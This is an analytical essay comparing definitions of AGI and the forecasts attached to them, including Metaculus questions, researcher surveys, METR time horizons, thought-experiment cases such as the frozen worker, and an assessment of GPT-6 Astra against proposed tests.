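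The mathematics part of an SAT exam had 58 questions in those years, so the limit came to about 520 questions. The College Board, which runs the SAT, put at least eight full practice exams on the web for free. A model trained on a large share of the web could therefore nearly reach the limit from one website, without counting the forums and revision guides that discuss the same questions. Its developers might not know how many exam questions its training data contained, because the questions would be scattered across billions of pages.

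A trader on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, noticed the problem in the comments on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* The trader bet that every current language model had SAT questions in its training data and predicted that nobody would bother to exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". If that is right, a strict reading of the clause would disqualify almost every leading model, even one that could do any mathematics a person can.

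Testing a model on an exam written after its training would ensure that the answers weren't in its training data, but it wouldn't enforce the clause, because the model could still have been trained on hundreds of older exams. The question also specifies exams from about 2015 to 2020, so a newer exam wouldn't qualify.

The 100-hour limit on play is much easier to enforce than the SAT clause because the play happens during the test and an observer can log it. Limits on resources work best when the tester supplies the resource. A tester could apply the idea behind the SAT clause by inventing a small branch of mathematics, giving a model and a class of students the same nine practice papers, and then testing both on a tenth. The tester still wouldn't know how much mathematics the model had learned in general, but would know exactly how much practice it had had on this kind of exam.

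AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has also used such limits. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists milestones from the group's 2016 survey, including beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played, about 50,000. The researchers' median date was around 2024, and the article marks the milestone as not yet achieved. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, nearly 100 times the limit. Outsiders could check whether a system met such a limit if the developer published the code and let them repeat the training.

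### A median date that has already passed

In March 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 14 October 2026. The question was still open after that date, which doesn't refute the forecasters because they gave a later date a 50% chance. By 26 October, the median was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029.

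The lower end of that range was already a month in the past. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers, but the question can also resolve to a past date under its rules. The official date is the day the developer first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Someone who believes GPT-6 Astra could already pass all four tests might therefore give a date in September 2026.

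The question resolves only after a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria. OpenAI has little reason to spend 100 hours on an old video game to resolve an outside forecasting question, and Greg Brockman's "I think we're there" didn't refer to these criteria. The forecast is therefore partly about whether anyone will run the tests. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote, so the result can still depend on their judgment.

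The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 used the Metaculus name but not the Metaculus criteria. Its creator said he would decide the outcome himself, provided a majority of "industry experts" agreed. One user objected in the comments that asking such experts was like asking a car salesman how good the car is. Traders there also disagreed about whether a system that couldn't play Montezuma's Revenge might still count, so they may have been betting on different events.

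### A model car and a two-hour conversation

In August 2020 Metaculus opened a harder question, about the "first general AI system". The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026 requires one system to meet four criteria. Only "some humans" need to be able to complete them.

The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can send text, images and audio, and judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine. It must assemble a large, detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. It must also solve at least 90% of a set of interview-style programming problems on the first attempt.

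Developers have reported scores above 90% on MMLU for leading models since 2024, and programming is one of these models' strongest skills. The conversation and car-assembly requirements are probably the main obstacles. A single demonstration is enough for either, so a robot that failed to assemble the car in its first 20 attempts could still pass on the twenty-first.

None of these criteria limits how the system learns, so a developer could train a robot on a million simulated model cars and buy every existing programming question. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises a similar worry that a rigid model might still qualify even if it can't create new capabilities for itself.

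The MMLU criterion is also harder for people to meet than it seems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who published the test in 2020, estimated that experts would average about 89.8% if each answered only in their own field. A person who reached 90% in all 57 subjects would be extraordinary. An earlier version of the question also required at least 75% in every subject. The 2026 text requires only the average, so a system could now offset a very weak subject with strong ones.

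In February 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. It was February 2033 in June 2026 and 8 November 2030 by late October. The forecast moved by more than two years in those four months, while the definition stayed much the same.

### What surveys ask researchers

AI Impacts asks survey respondents to estimate when the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will reach 50%, assuming scientific work continues without major disruption. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the estimate was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, from December 2024.

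"Every task" is an extreme standard, because HLMI would not exist even if machines outperformed people at everything except carving violins. The cost condition is also strict, because a machine that did a lawyer's work perfectly at twice the lawyer's fee would not count. But that condition applies only to the cost of doing the work. It doesn't limit how much a developer spends teaching the machine or how many examples the machine needs.

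The survey also asks when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The median answer was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 median for every task. In the 2023 round the gap was 69 years. The two answers seem inconsistent, since a job consists of tasks, and machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. The authors say the reason for the gap is unclear. In earlier rounds, the occupation question first asked people about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task".

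The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. According to Lee, the institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported median forecasts for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters.

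Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave this an 80% chance. The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, and their overall median would be later. Comparing 2050 with AI Impacts' unconditional 2042 understates the difference.

A looser definition produces much earlier answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. On this definition, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. The median answer was therefore three to five years. The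 definition doesn't specify how wide the range of tasks must be, or how much training the system may have before it tries new ones.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a narrower milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. It is reached roughly when an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. No company will ever face exactly this choice between automated and human researchers. Choosing the automated ones would be a good sign that they were better at AI research, but it would not show whether they could learn other jobs.

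### Hours of work instead of hours of learning

Some definitions replace the single threshold with a scale of time. In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, called a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t per task. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short passage, for example, and a one-day AGI would have to write an insightful essay or develop a new app.

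In this definition, t is the time a person spends doing a task, such as the surgeon's two hours over an operation, not the time spent learning to do it. It does not limit how long the system works or what its developers spend on training it.

The difference between working and learning becomes less clear at the longer levels. Ngo's examples for a one-month AGI include becoming proficient in a new field. Somebody who spends a month on an unfamiliar project has to learn much of what it requires along the way. A month-long test on new material could therefore measure learning, if neither the AI nor the humans knew the material at the start.

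METR's time horizon applies a similar idea to a particular set of tasks, mostly in software. METR times skilled people on each task, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agent's results. In simplified form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the horizon, and k controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the agent succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon is not the length of time the agent can keep working, since it may finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

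METR's own research shows that a measure of working time can include a lot of learning. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR compared people who maintained its software with outside contractors fixing the same problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Both groups could program, but the maintainers already knew the code. A problem that took a maintainer one hour could therefore count as a one-hour task or an 18-hour task, depending on whom METR timed.

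The measure is also unreliable above 16 hours with METR's current tasks, as METR warned in May. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, at 16 hours or more. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times the 16-hour limit, so METR can't use its current tasks to tell whether a model is close to Ngo's one-month level, even in software.

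The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. METR's horizon for the best models of mid-2024 was under half an hour. Some of this difference comes from the standard of success, because a worker may accept a merely adequate letter, while a program with one error fails METR's automatic checks.

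### Definitions, groups and dates

Ngo's levels and METR's horizon have no median date attached. The other definitions give the following results.

| Definition | Who answered | When | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | probably 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users | October 2026 | September 2027 | none |
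| Cybernews's AGI | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | in three to five years | none |
| First general AI system | Metaculus users | October 2026 | November 2030 | none |
| HLMI | published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | no major disruption to science |
| All occupations automatable | published AI researchers | December 2024 | 2098 | no major disruption to science |
| The institute's AGI | superforecasters | April to May 2026 | 2047 | AGI before 2100 |
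| The institute's AGI | experts | April to May 2026 | 2050 | AGI before 2100 |

The difficulty of the definitions doesn't explain the whole spread of dates, as the two main surveys show. AI Impacts' definition, HLMI, requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on 10% of the rest, and accepts five times the human cost. Its standard of skill may be higher, but a machine that met AI Impacts' definition would probably meet the institute's as well. If everyone agreed about the technology, the institute's date should therefore be earlier. It is eight years later, although its panel answered more than a year after AI Impacts' respondents and had seen much better models.

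At least part of that must be due to who was asked. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. These biases could shift the forecast date in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

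A forecasting contest about AI progress in 2025 offers a cleaner comparison, since it used nearly the same definition of HLMI as AI Impacts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the contest's 421 entrants, who were mostly junior and came mainly through posts on X and the newsletter of AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives their median forecast as 2030, which is 12 years earlier than the published researchers' median. That article mentions only cognitive tasks, so a small part of the gap may come from how entrants read the question, but most of it probably reflects who chose to enter.

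The entrants were about right on the following year's benchmark scores, which is a reason to take their short-term forecasts seriously. Their accuracy is weaker evidence about HLMI, because forecasting next year's test scores doesn't require a view on how machines will learn jobs such as roof repair.

Groups also disagree about questions that don't mention AGI. In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median AI forecasting expert gave a 20% chance that AI will soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. On the institute's AGI question, however, superforecasters gave a slightly earlier date than the experts did.

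Wording alone can have an even larger effect. The forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" are 56 years apart in a single survey, so a difference between groups can't explain the gap, and neither achievement is obviously harder. Most of the gap probably comes from how people respond to the question, so a difference of ten or twenty years between two other definitions in the table may be weak evidence of which is harder to meet.

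On Metaculus, where the two questions attract many of the same users, the harder definition adds about three years to the forecast. This is probably the table's best estimate of the effect of changing the definition, though it covers only one pair of questions. The difference is only about a year larger than the shift in the general AI forecast between June and October 2026. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria as Metaculus's general AI question, and at one point its traders' expected year was 2036. An expected year is an average, so a few very late forecasts can pull it well past the median.

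Researchers could separate these effects by randomly assigning 800 forecasters to four definitions, 200 to each, and collecting all the answers in the same week. Since the four groups would be alike on average, any large difference between their medians would come from the wording. Repeating the experiment with published researchers and superforecasters would show how much the answers depend on who is asked. One of the four definitions should limit a system to the training a new employee gets, because every definition in the table sets no limit on training examples, except for the SAT clause and the 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge.

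## Cases on which the definitions disagree

A test of intelligence can pass a test-taker that relies on a trick, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that a test can also fail a test-taker that is merely unfamiliar with the procedure. A definition of AGI can lead to both errors, which are easiest to find in cases where the definitions disagree.

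### Five cases

The frozen worker is a system trained on every job that exists today. It does each of them as well as a good professional. It can use new facts, such as a client's latest invoices, but it can't learn a new skill.

The gifted teenager learns very quickly but knows little. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever imagined producing a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who doesn't know much yet and still has to learn a profession (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

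The data-hungry learner can learn anything a person can, but it needs a thousand times as many examples. Its makers can collect them cheaply.

The forgetful learner knows as much as a leading language model and picks up a new task as fast as a person does, but at the end of each session it loses everything it learned during that session.

The ordinary adult has a secondary-school education and one job.

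The learning definition must be adjusted before it can be applied to an ordinary adult. The formula given earlier requires a system to match the human comparator on nearly all tasks. If the comparator is the median person, an ordinary adult will fail, because they will perform below the median on about half the tasks. A better pass mark is the level at which employers keep people on after normal training, and the tasks should be ones that the great majority of adults can learn. The table uses this adjusted definition and also requires the learner to retain its earlier skills. The other columns are a benchmark definition that requires 90% on 20 professional exams, Demis Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task", and OpenAI's "most economically valuable work".

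| Case | Learning definition | 20 exams | Any cognitive task | Most valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen worker | no | yes | no, because people can learn new tasks | yes, until the work changes |
| Gifted teenager | yes | no | no | no |
| Data-hungry learner | no | yes, once trained | no, where few examples exist | yes, once trained, if the data exist |
| Forgetful learner | no | yes | no | probably not |
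| Ordinary adult | yes | no | no | no |

A different benchmark would change the exam column. The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues has a pass mark of 100%, so it would exclude all five cases. The frozen worker and the forgetful learner would score zero on long-term memory storage. The data-hungry learner would need to hear a story many times to recall it, and the teenager and the adult would not know enough.

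### Which verdicts look wrong

The frozen worker can do everyone's job now, but suppose that 10% of today's tasks drop out of use each year and new ones take their place. It could do 59% of the work after five years and 48% after seven, when it would no longer meet OpenAI's definition even though its abilities hadn't changed. It would always pass the 20 exams, because the exams stay the same. Benchmark definitions that test only existing knowledge would therefore still call it an AGI, which counts heavily against them.

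The makers could keep the system up to date by retraining it every year. Then the company as a whole would be learning, because its engineers would notice what had changed and its experts would prepare the new examples. A customer might not care whether the system or the company does the learning, but the difference matters for the definition, because crediting the system with learning the new work would include crediting it with what the engineers and experts did.

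The exams also exclude the ordinary adult, which is a mistake if people are the one agreed example of general intelligence. OpenAI's definition excludes the ordinary adult too, but this matters less if the purpose is to identify machines that could transform the economy. Hassabis's wording, read literally, excludes all five cases. It excludes the frozen worker only because it sets a standard that no person meets.

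The gifted teenager is a harder case, because a learning definition calls this person generally intelligent years before they can do any skilled job. An employer who bought an "AGI" and got a beginner might feel cheated. Sutskever wouldn't call the teenager an AGI either. He told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He thought the idea of AGI had overshot its target, not that people fall short, and he agreed when Patel described the alternative as a mind that can learn every job instead of one that already knows them all. Sutskever and the supporters of learning definitions therefore value the same ability and disagree only about whether to call it AGI.

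The forgetful learner would pass a learning definition that didn't test retention, so the definition needs that test.

Learning definitions exclude a system that needs a thousand times as much data as a person to learn each task, and this counts against them. If its makers can collect that much data for every task, the system will eventually do everything people do, and a government preparing for mass unemployment would want the definition to include it. The best defence of learning definitions is that no such system could exist.

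### Could a poor learner do all the work?

That defence assumes that real work keeps producing new situations and depends on private information, and that a system which learns far less efficiently than people can't cope with these because too few examples exist. If both assumptions hold, only a system with roughly human learning efficiency could automate all work, and neither the frozen worker nor the data-hungry learner could do every job for long.

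The premise about private information is well supported. Psychotherapy sessions are confidential, so few recordings exist, and even lecturers who train therapists have trouble finding real sessions to show their students. Business negotiations often leave no public record. An obscure machine in a factory may not appear in any online video. A person can learn these jobs by watching a colleague for a few weeks, but a system that needed a thousand times as much material would have nowhere to get it.

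Patel (2025) writes that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus could tidy up his automatically generated transcripts but couldn't improve over time or learn his preferences, so he still hired a person. He estimated that if AI progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. In a later talk on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that a fixed set of skills can't automate even one job, because a worker's tasks change from day to day.

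This may be true of whole jobs, but it could give a misleading picture of employment. Suppose a claims clerk spends 95% of their working time on routine tasks and 5% on new ones. An insurer with 20 clerks could give the routine work to a frozen system and keep one clerk for the rest. Nineteen clerks would lose their jobs, even though the system could not do the whole job. The argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a poor learner could do *all* work than against the claim that it could do *most* work, and OpenAI's definition requires only most.

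Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, had told Patel the opposite. They expected data on white-collar tasks to be valuable enough, and easy enough to collect, for companies to automate those tasks within five years, even with models that lacked general intelligence. The disagreement is largely about how much office work is rare or private. Researchers could measure this by following a few hundred workers for a month and recording how often each faced a task with, say, fewer than 20 earlier examples anywhere in the firm.

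*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), an essay by Patel, argues that AI companies' spending suggests they expect models to go on learning badly. The companies pay other firms to build environments in which models practice navigating a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, and in Patel's view this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. But a company could sensibly buy training that it expected to be obsolete in three years if it needed that training to satisfy customers this year, so the spending is only weak evidence of what the company expects.

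### Years of StarCraft

The standard example of inefficient learning is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated a large collection of human games, because the game was too complex to learn by trial and error alone. DeepMind then had many versions of the program play each other, for the equivalent of 60,000 years by one count. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have 23 years of practice, so by that count AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much.

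The ratio depends on whose practice is counted. DeepMind said that each agent in an early version of AlphaStar had played for up to 200 years, which is about nine times the imaginary 35-year-old's total. The 60,000 years include the practice of the agent's opponents. Human professionals also learn from well-practised opponents, and nobody adds those people's hours to theirs. The human total is far too high, though, because it assumes 16 hours of play a day from birth, and this favours AlphaStar. AlphaStar clearly needed far more games than a person, but the figure of 2,500 shouldn't be taken as a general ratio between the practice machines and humans need.

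Even a well-trained program could struggle in StarCraft if its opponents kept adapting to it. Some leading players have suggested that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the top league is small and its members met the program often enough to find its weaknesses. This is conjecture, and AlphaStar's anonymity in its public matches would have made those weaknesses harder to find. Even so, a program that has stopped learning might win a five-game match but lose a hundred-game match, because only its opponent would improve between games.

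AlphaStar also started with no knowledge of anything except StarCraft, so it is good evidence about systems that learn each task from scratch, but much weaker evidence about a model that brings broad knowledge to a new task.

### Driverless cars and a power cut

Driving is a better test of the argument because it is ordinary paid work and conditions on the road keep changing. It is also fairly routine, so if systems that need large amounts of data can't drive, they seem unlikely to be able to do social work or scientific research.

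In February 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The AGI Society includes Waymo's crash comparisons among established measures of ability outside text. Waymo achieved these results without a car that can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager might.

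Sceptics reply that safety is only one part of competence, since a parked car is also safe. Waymo chooses where its cars operate, and its staff can advise the cars remotely. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said that driverless cars were still nowhere near finished and that more people helped run them than passengers might think.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 provided evidence for both sides. Many traffic lights failed, and a number of Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent confirmation requests to remote staff, and they sent so many at once that the staff fell behind. The system had the right rule for an unusual event but still depended on people when the event was widespread.

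Driverless cars show that a system can do much valuable work in a changing environment without learning as efficiently as a person, but they don't show that it can do the whole job.

### Speed, low cost and copying

Machines have several advantages, including speed, that might make up for inefficient learning. DeepMind could fit AlphaStar's years of practice into weeks because a computer can run StarCraft much faster than people play it. This works wherever a good simulation exists, but it doesn't help a system learn how a particular client reacts to bad news, because the client can't go through the conversation a thousand times.

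Low cost helps when someone can check an answer quickly. Suppose a system finds a correct solution once in every 1,000 attempts, at $1 an attempt. If a program can recognise the correct one, as it can with many proofs and some software, the solution costs about $1,000. If a lawyer has to spend ten minutes on each attempt, checking all 1,000 takes about 167 hours, so a system that is useful for mathematics could be useless for legal work.

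Copying allows companies to pool rare cases. If a procedure comes up six times in each firm and a system needs 6,000 examples to learn it, 1,000 firms could together supply enough. But they would have to share their records, and often the difficulty is that each firm does the procedure differently.

Patel argues in one essay that the *collective* advantages of AI workers get too little attention. On his podcast, he described billions of human-like minds on servers, copying and merging what they learn, which he expects within a decade or two. But he is describing copies of a system that already learns well. Copying multiplies what the original can learn, so it adds little when the original can't learn the task from the available cases.

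### Learning within a session

In-context learning is the best reply to the argument, because a model may learn efficiently once it is trained even though pretraining is inefficient. When its harness preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra usually finished the levels of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than the human baseline, so it doesn't need a thousand times a person's experience for every new task.

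Patel's transcripts illustrate the practical dispute. He could put his past corrections in the model's input, or a developcould train a version of the model on them, and either might well be enough. For many other tasks, a model's main weakness may be something other than learning on the job, such as poor judgment or slow use of a computer. But a person would have learned Patel's preferences without anyone setting up a training procedure, and would still remember them the following year.

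The remaining problem is retention. In early 2026 Todd estimated that models could learn from about a week of experience, roughly as much as fit in their input. Astra's input limit of about 1.05 million tokens gives a similar figure. If a clerk handles 40 claims a day at 2,000 tokens each, the input will be full after 13 working days, and adding new claims will then require removing some of what it holds.

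Developers are working around this with notes. When Astra works in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it can keep notes from one full input to the next and search earlier messages and results. Arbisoft, a software company that uses these tools, explains in *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?* that the usual alternative, an automatic summary, can lose details such as why an earlier repair failed. The note-keeping feature was still experimental at the time. Such notes should help a model remember facts. It is less clear that they can replace practice, because someone who has read detailed notes on bargaining may still bargain badly.

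Patel predicted in his December essay that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that human-level learning, his own standard, might take another five to ten years. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he was less sceptical than Patel about many of these points. Astra's notes fit Patel's picture of gradual progress, but one would also expect to see such notes early on if Mowshowitz is right.

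A narrower version of the argument still holds. To automate all work, a system would need to learn from scarce examples and remember what it learned. It wouldn't need to acquire general knowledge and skills as efficiently as a child does, because developers pay for pretraining once and can use the result everywhere. The frozen worker therefore probably couldn't do all work for long, and the data-hungry learner couldn't do jobs for which the data don't exist. A model with expensive pretraining, quick learning afterwards and a reliable memory might avoid both limitations.

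### What Astra has taken and what it has not

GPT-6 Astra most resembles the forgetful learner. It knows a great deal and learns some new tasks quickly, but its weights don't change as it works, so anything it keeps has to go into notes. The AGI Society compared it with a long list of tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built the machine. The Piaget-MacGyver Room tests whether a machine can solve problems it has never seen, using only the objects in a room. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test puts an agent in a series of automatically generated environments and adjusts to the agent's speed and ability, which makes it a more practical version of Legg and Hutter's measure.

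The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, and it notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The table adds evidence from other sources for several well-known tests.

| Proposed test | Evidence on Astra | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | an independent test | better than the human baseline on most levels with its reasoning preserved, but the test has no pass mark for AGI |
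| Turing test | earlier GPT models only | not taken |
| Lovelace Test | earlier GPT models only | not taken |
| Marcus-Brundage list | Gary Marcus's estimate | one or two tasks out of ten, with a pass mark of eight |
| OpenAI's charter | scores on office and computer tasks | not established |
| Coffee test | none from a model without a body | would need a robot |

Marcus's estimate, reported in Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, is the closest thing in the table to a failed test, but it is one critic's opinion, not the result of a trial. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. Forrester is right about the three prize-level tasks, so a low score on the list is poor evidence that Astra lacks ordinary human intelligence. It would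 be more useful to know which of the seven ordinary tasks Astra fails, especially whether it can learn a new video game in a few hours.

The results relevant to OpenAI's own definition are mixed. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Business Standard reports 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which requires it to automate a multi-step process. These are large improvements, but a percentage of tasks completed doesn't show whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. The benchmarks also measure one task at a time, so they can't show whether Astra would be better at a job after a month in it.

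Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed several scores in its announcement within about a day of publishing it, raising some of them. The changes may have been honest corrections, but they are a good reason to prefer outside testers' results to OpenAI's own figures.

Later assessments still disagree. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, written after OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That describes the ARC-AGI-3 result poorly, because the two harnesses differed mainly in how much of its own reasoning the model could keep. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, raised a better objection when he told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific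 part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. Forrester nevertheless concluded that AGI had arrived. In November, Ethan Mollick still described a newer Anthropic model as "almost" AGI.

### A framework for judging the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) proposes a way of comparing definitions before anyone applies them to a system. The framework rates each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. Its purpose is public adjudication, meaning that independent judges should be able to decide whether a system qualifies. The table gives the ratings for a definition based on performance and one based on Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency.

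| Criterion | What a good definition provides | Performance | Skill acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test | a test whose outcome competent judges would agree on | partial | high |
| Generality | a broad range of tasks fixed in advance, or transfer to unprepared conditions | low | high |
| Autonomy | a clear statement of whether the system must set its own goals | low | partial |
| Comparison | a precise standard or comparison group | low | high |
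| Stability | a rule that means the same thing over time | low | partial |

A separate audit of the institutions behind a definition records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones refuses to combine any of this into a total, because a single number would hide the disagreements the framework is meant to expose.

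The main fault of the performance-based definition is that the person making a claim can choose the tasks. They can also leave "human" vague and compare the system with whichever group suits them. Aguilera Briones gives the example of a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim uses the comparison group from the test by Hendrycks and colleagues but drops their requirement that the system match that adult across every ability. It could be accepted only under the performance-based definition, and only if the judges considered the chosen tasks broad enough.

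The skill-acquisition definition does better because it requires success on unfamiliar tasks. However, it doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs, and the ARC puzzles may measure an aptitude for one type of problem. Each new version of ARC has also been harder than the last, so scores on different versions aren't comparable. Aguilera Briones approves of how openly the designers made these changes, but still marks the definition down for stability.

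Some of the ratings are questionable. The skill-acquisition definition gets a high rating for its test, although the ARC Prize Foundation has set no score at which a system becomes an AGI. Under the framework, a definition is usable only if a system can fail it, so "partial" would be fairer. The performance-based definition is a composite that Aguilera Briones wrote, so its low ratings don't apply to every definition of that kind. One that named its tasks and comparison group in advance would do much better. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and rated them alone, and says that independent judges still have to test the method.

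The framework's examples come from 2024 and 2025, when AI systems still did badly on ARC-AGI-2. Their poor scores were a good reason to deny that those systems learned new puzzles as people do. After Astra's results, the case against calling it an AGI must rest on other grounds, such as its memory and the narrow range of the games.

The audit is more useful for Astra than the ratings are. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, built the model, published most of the scores and stands to gain from a favourable verdict. This doesn't make Greg Brockman's claim false, but an outsider who wanted to contest it would have no agreed certifier to appeal to.
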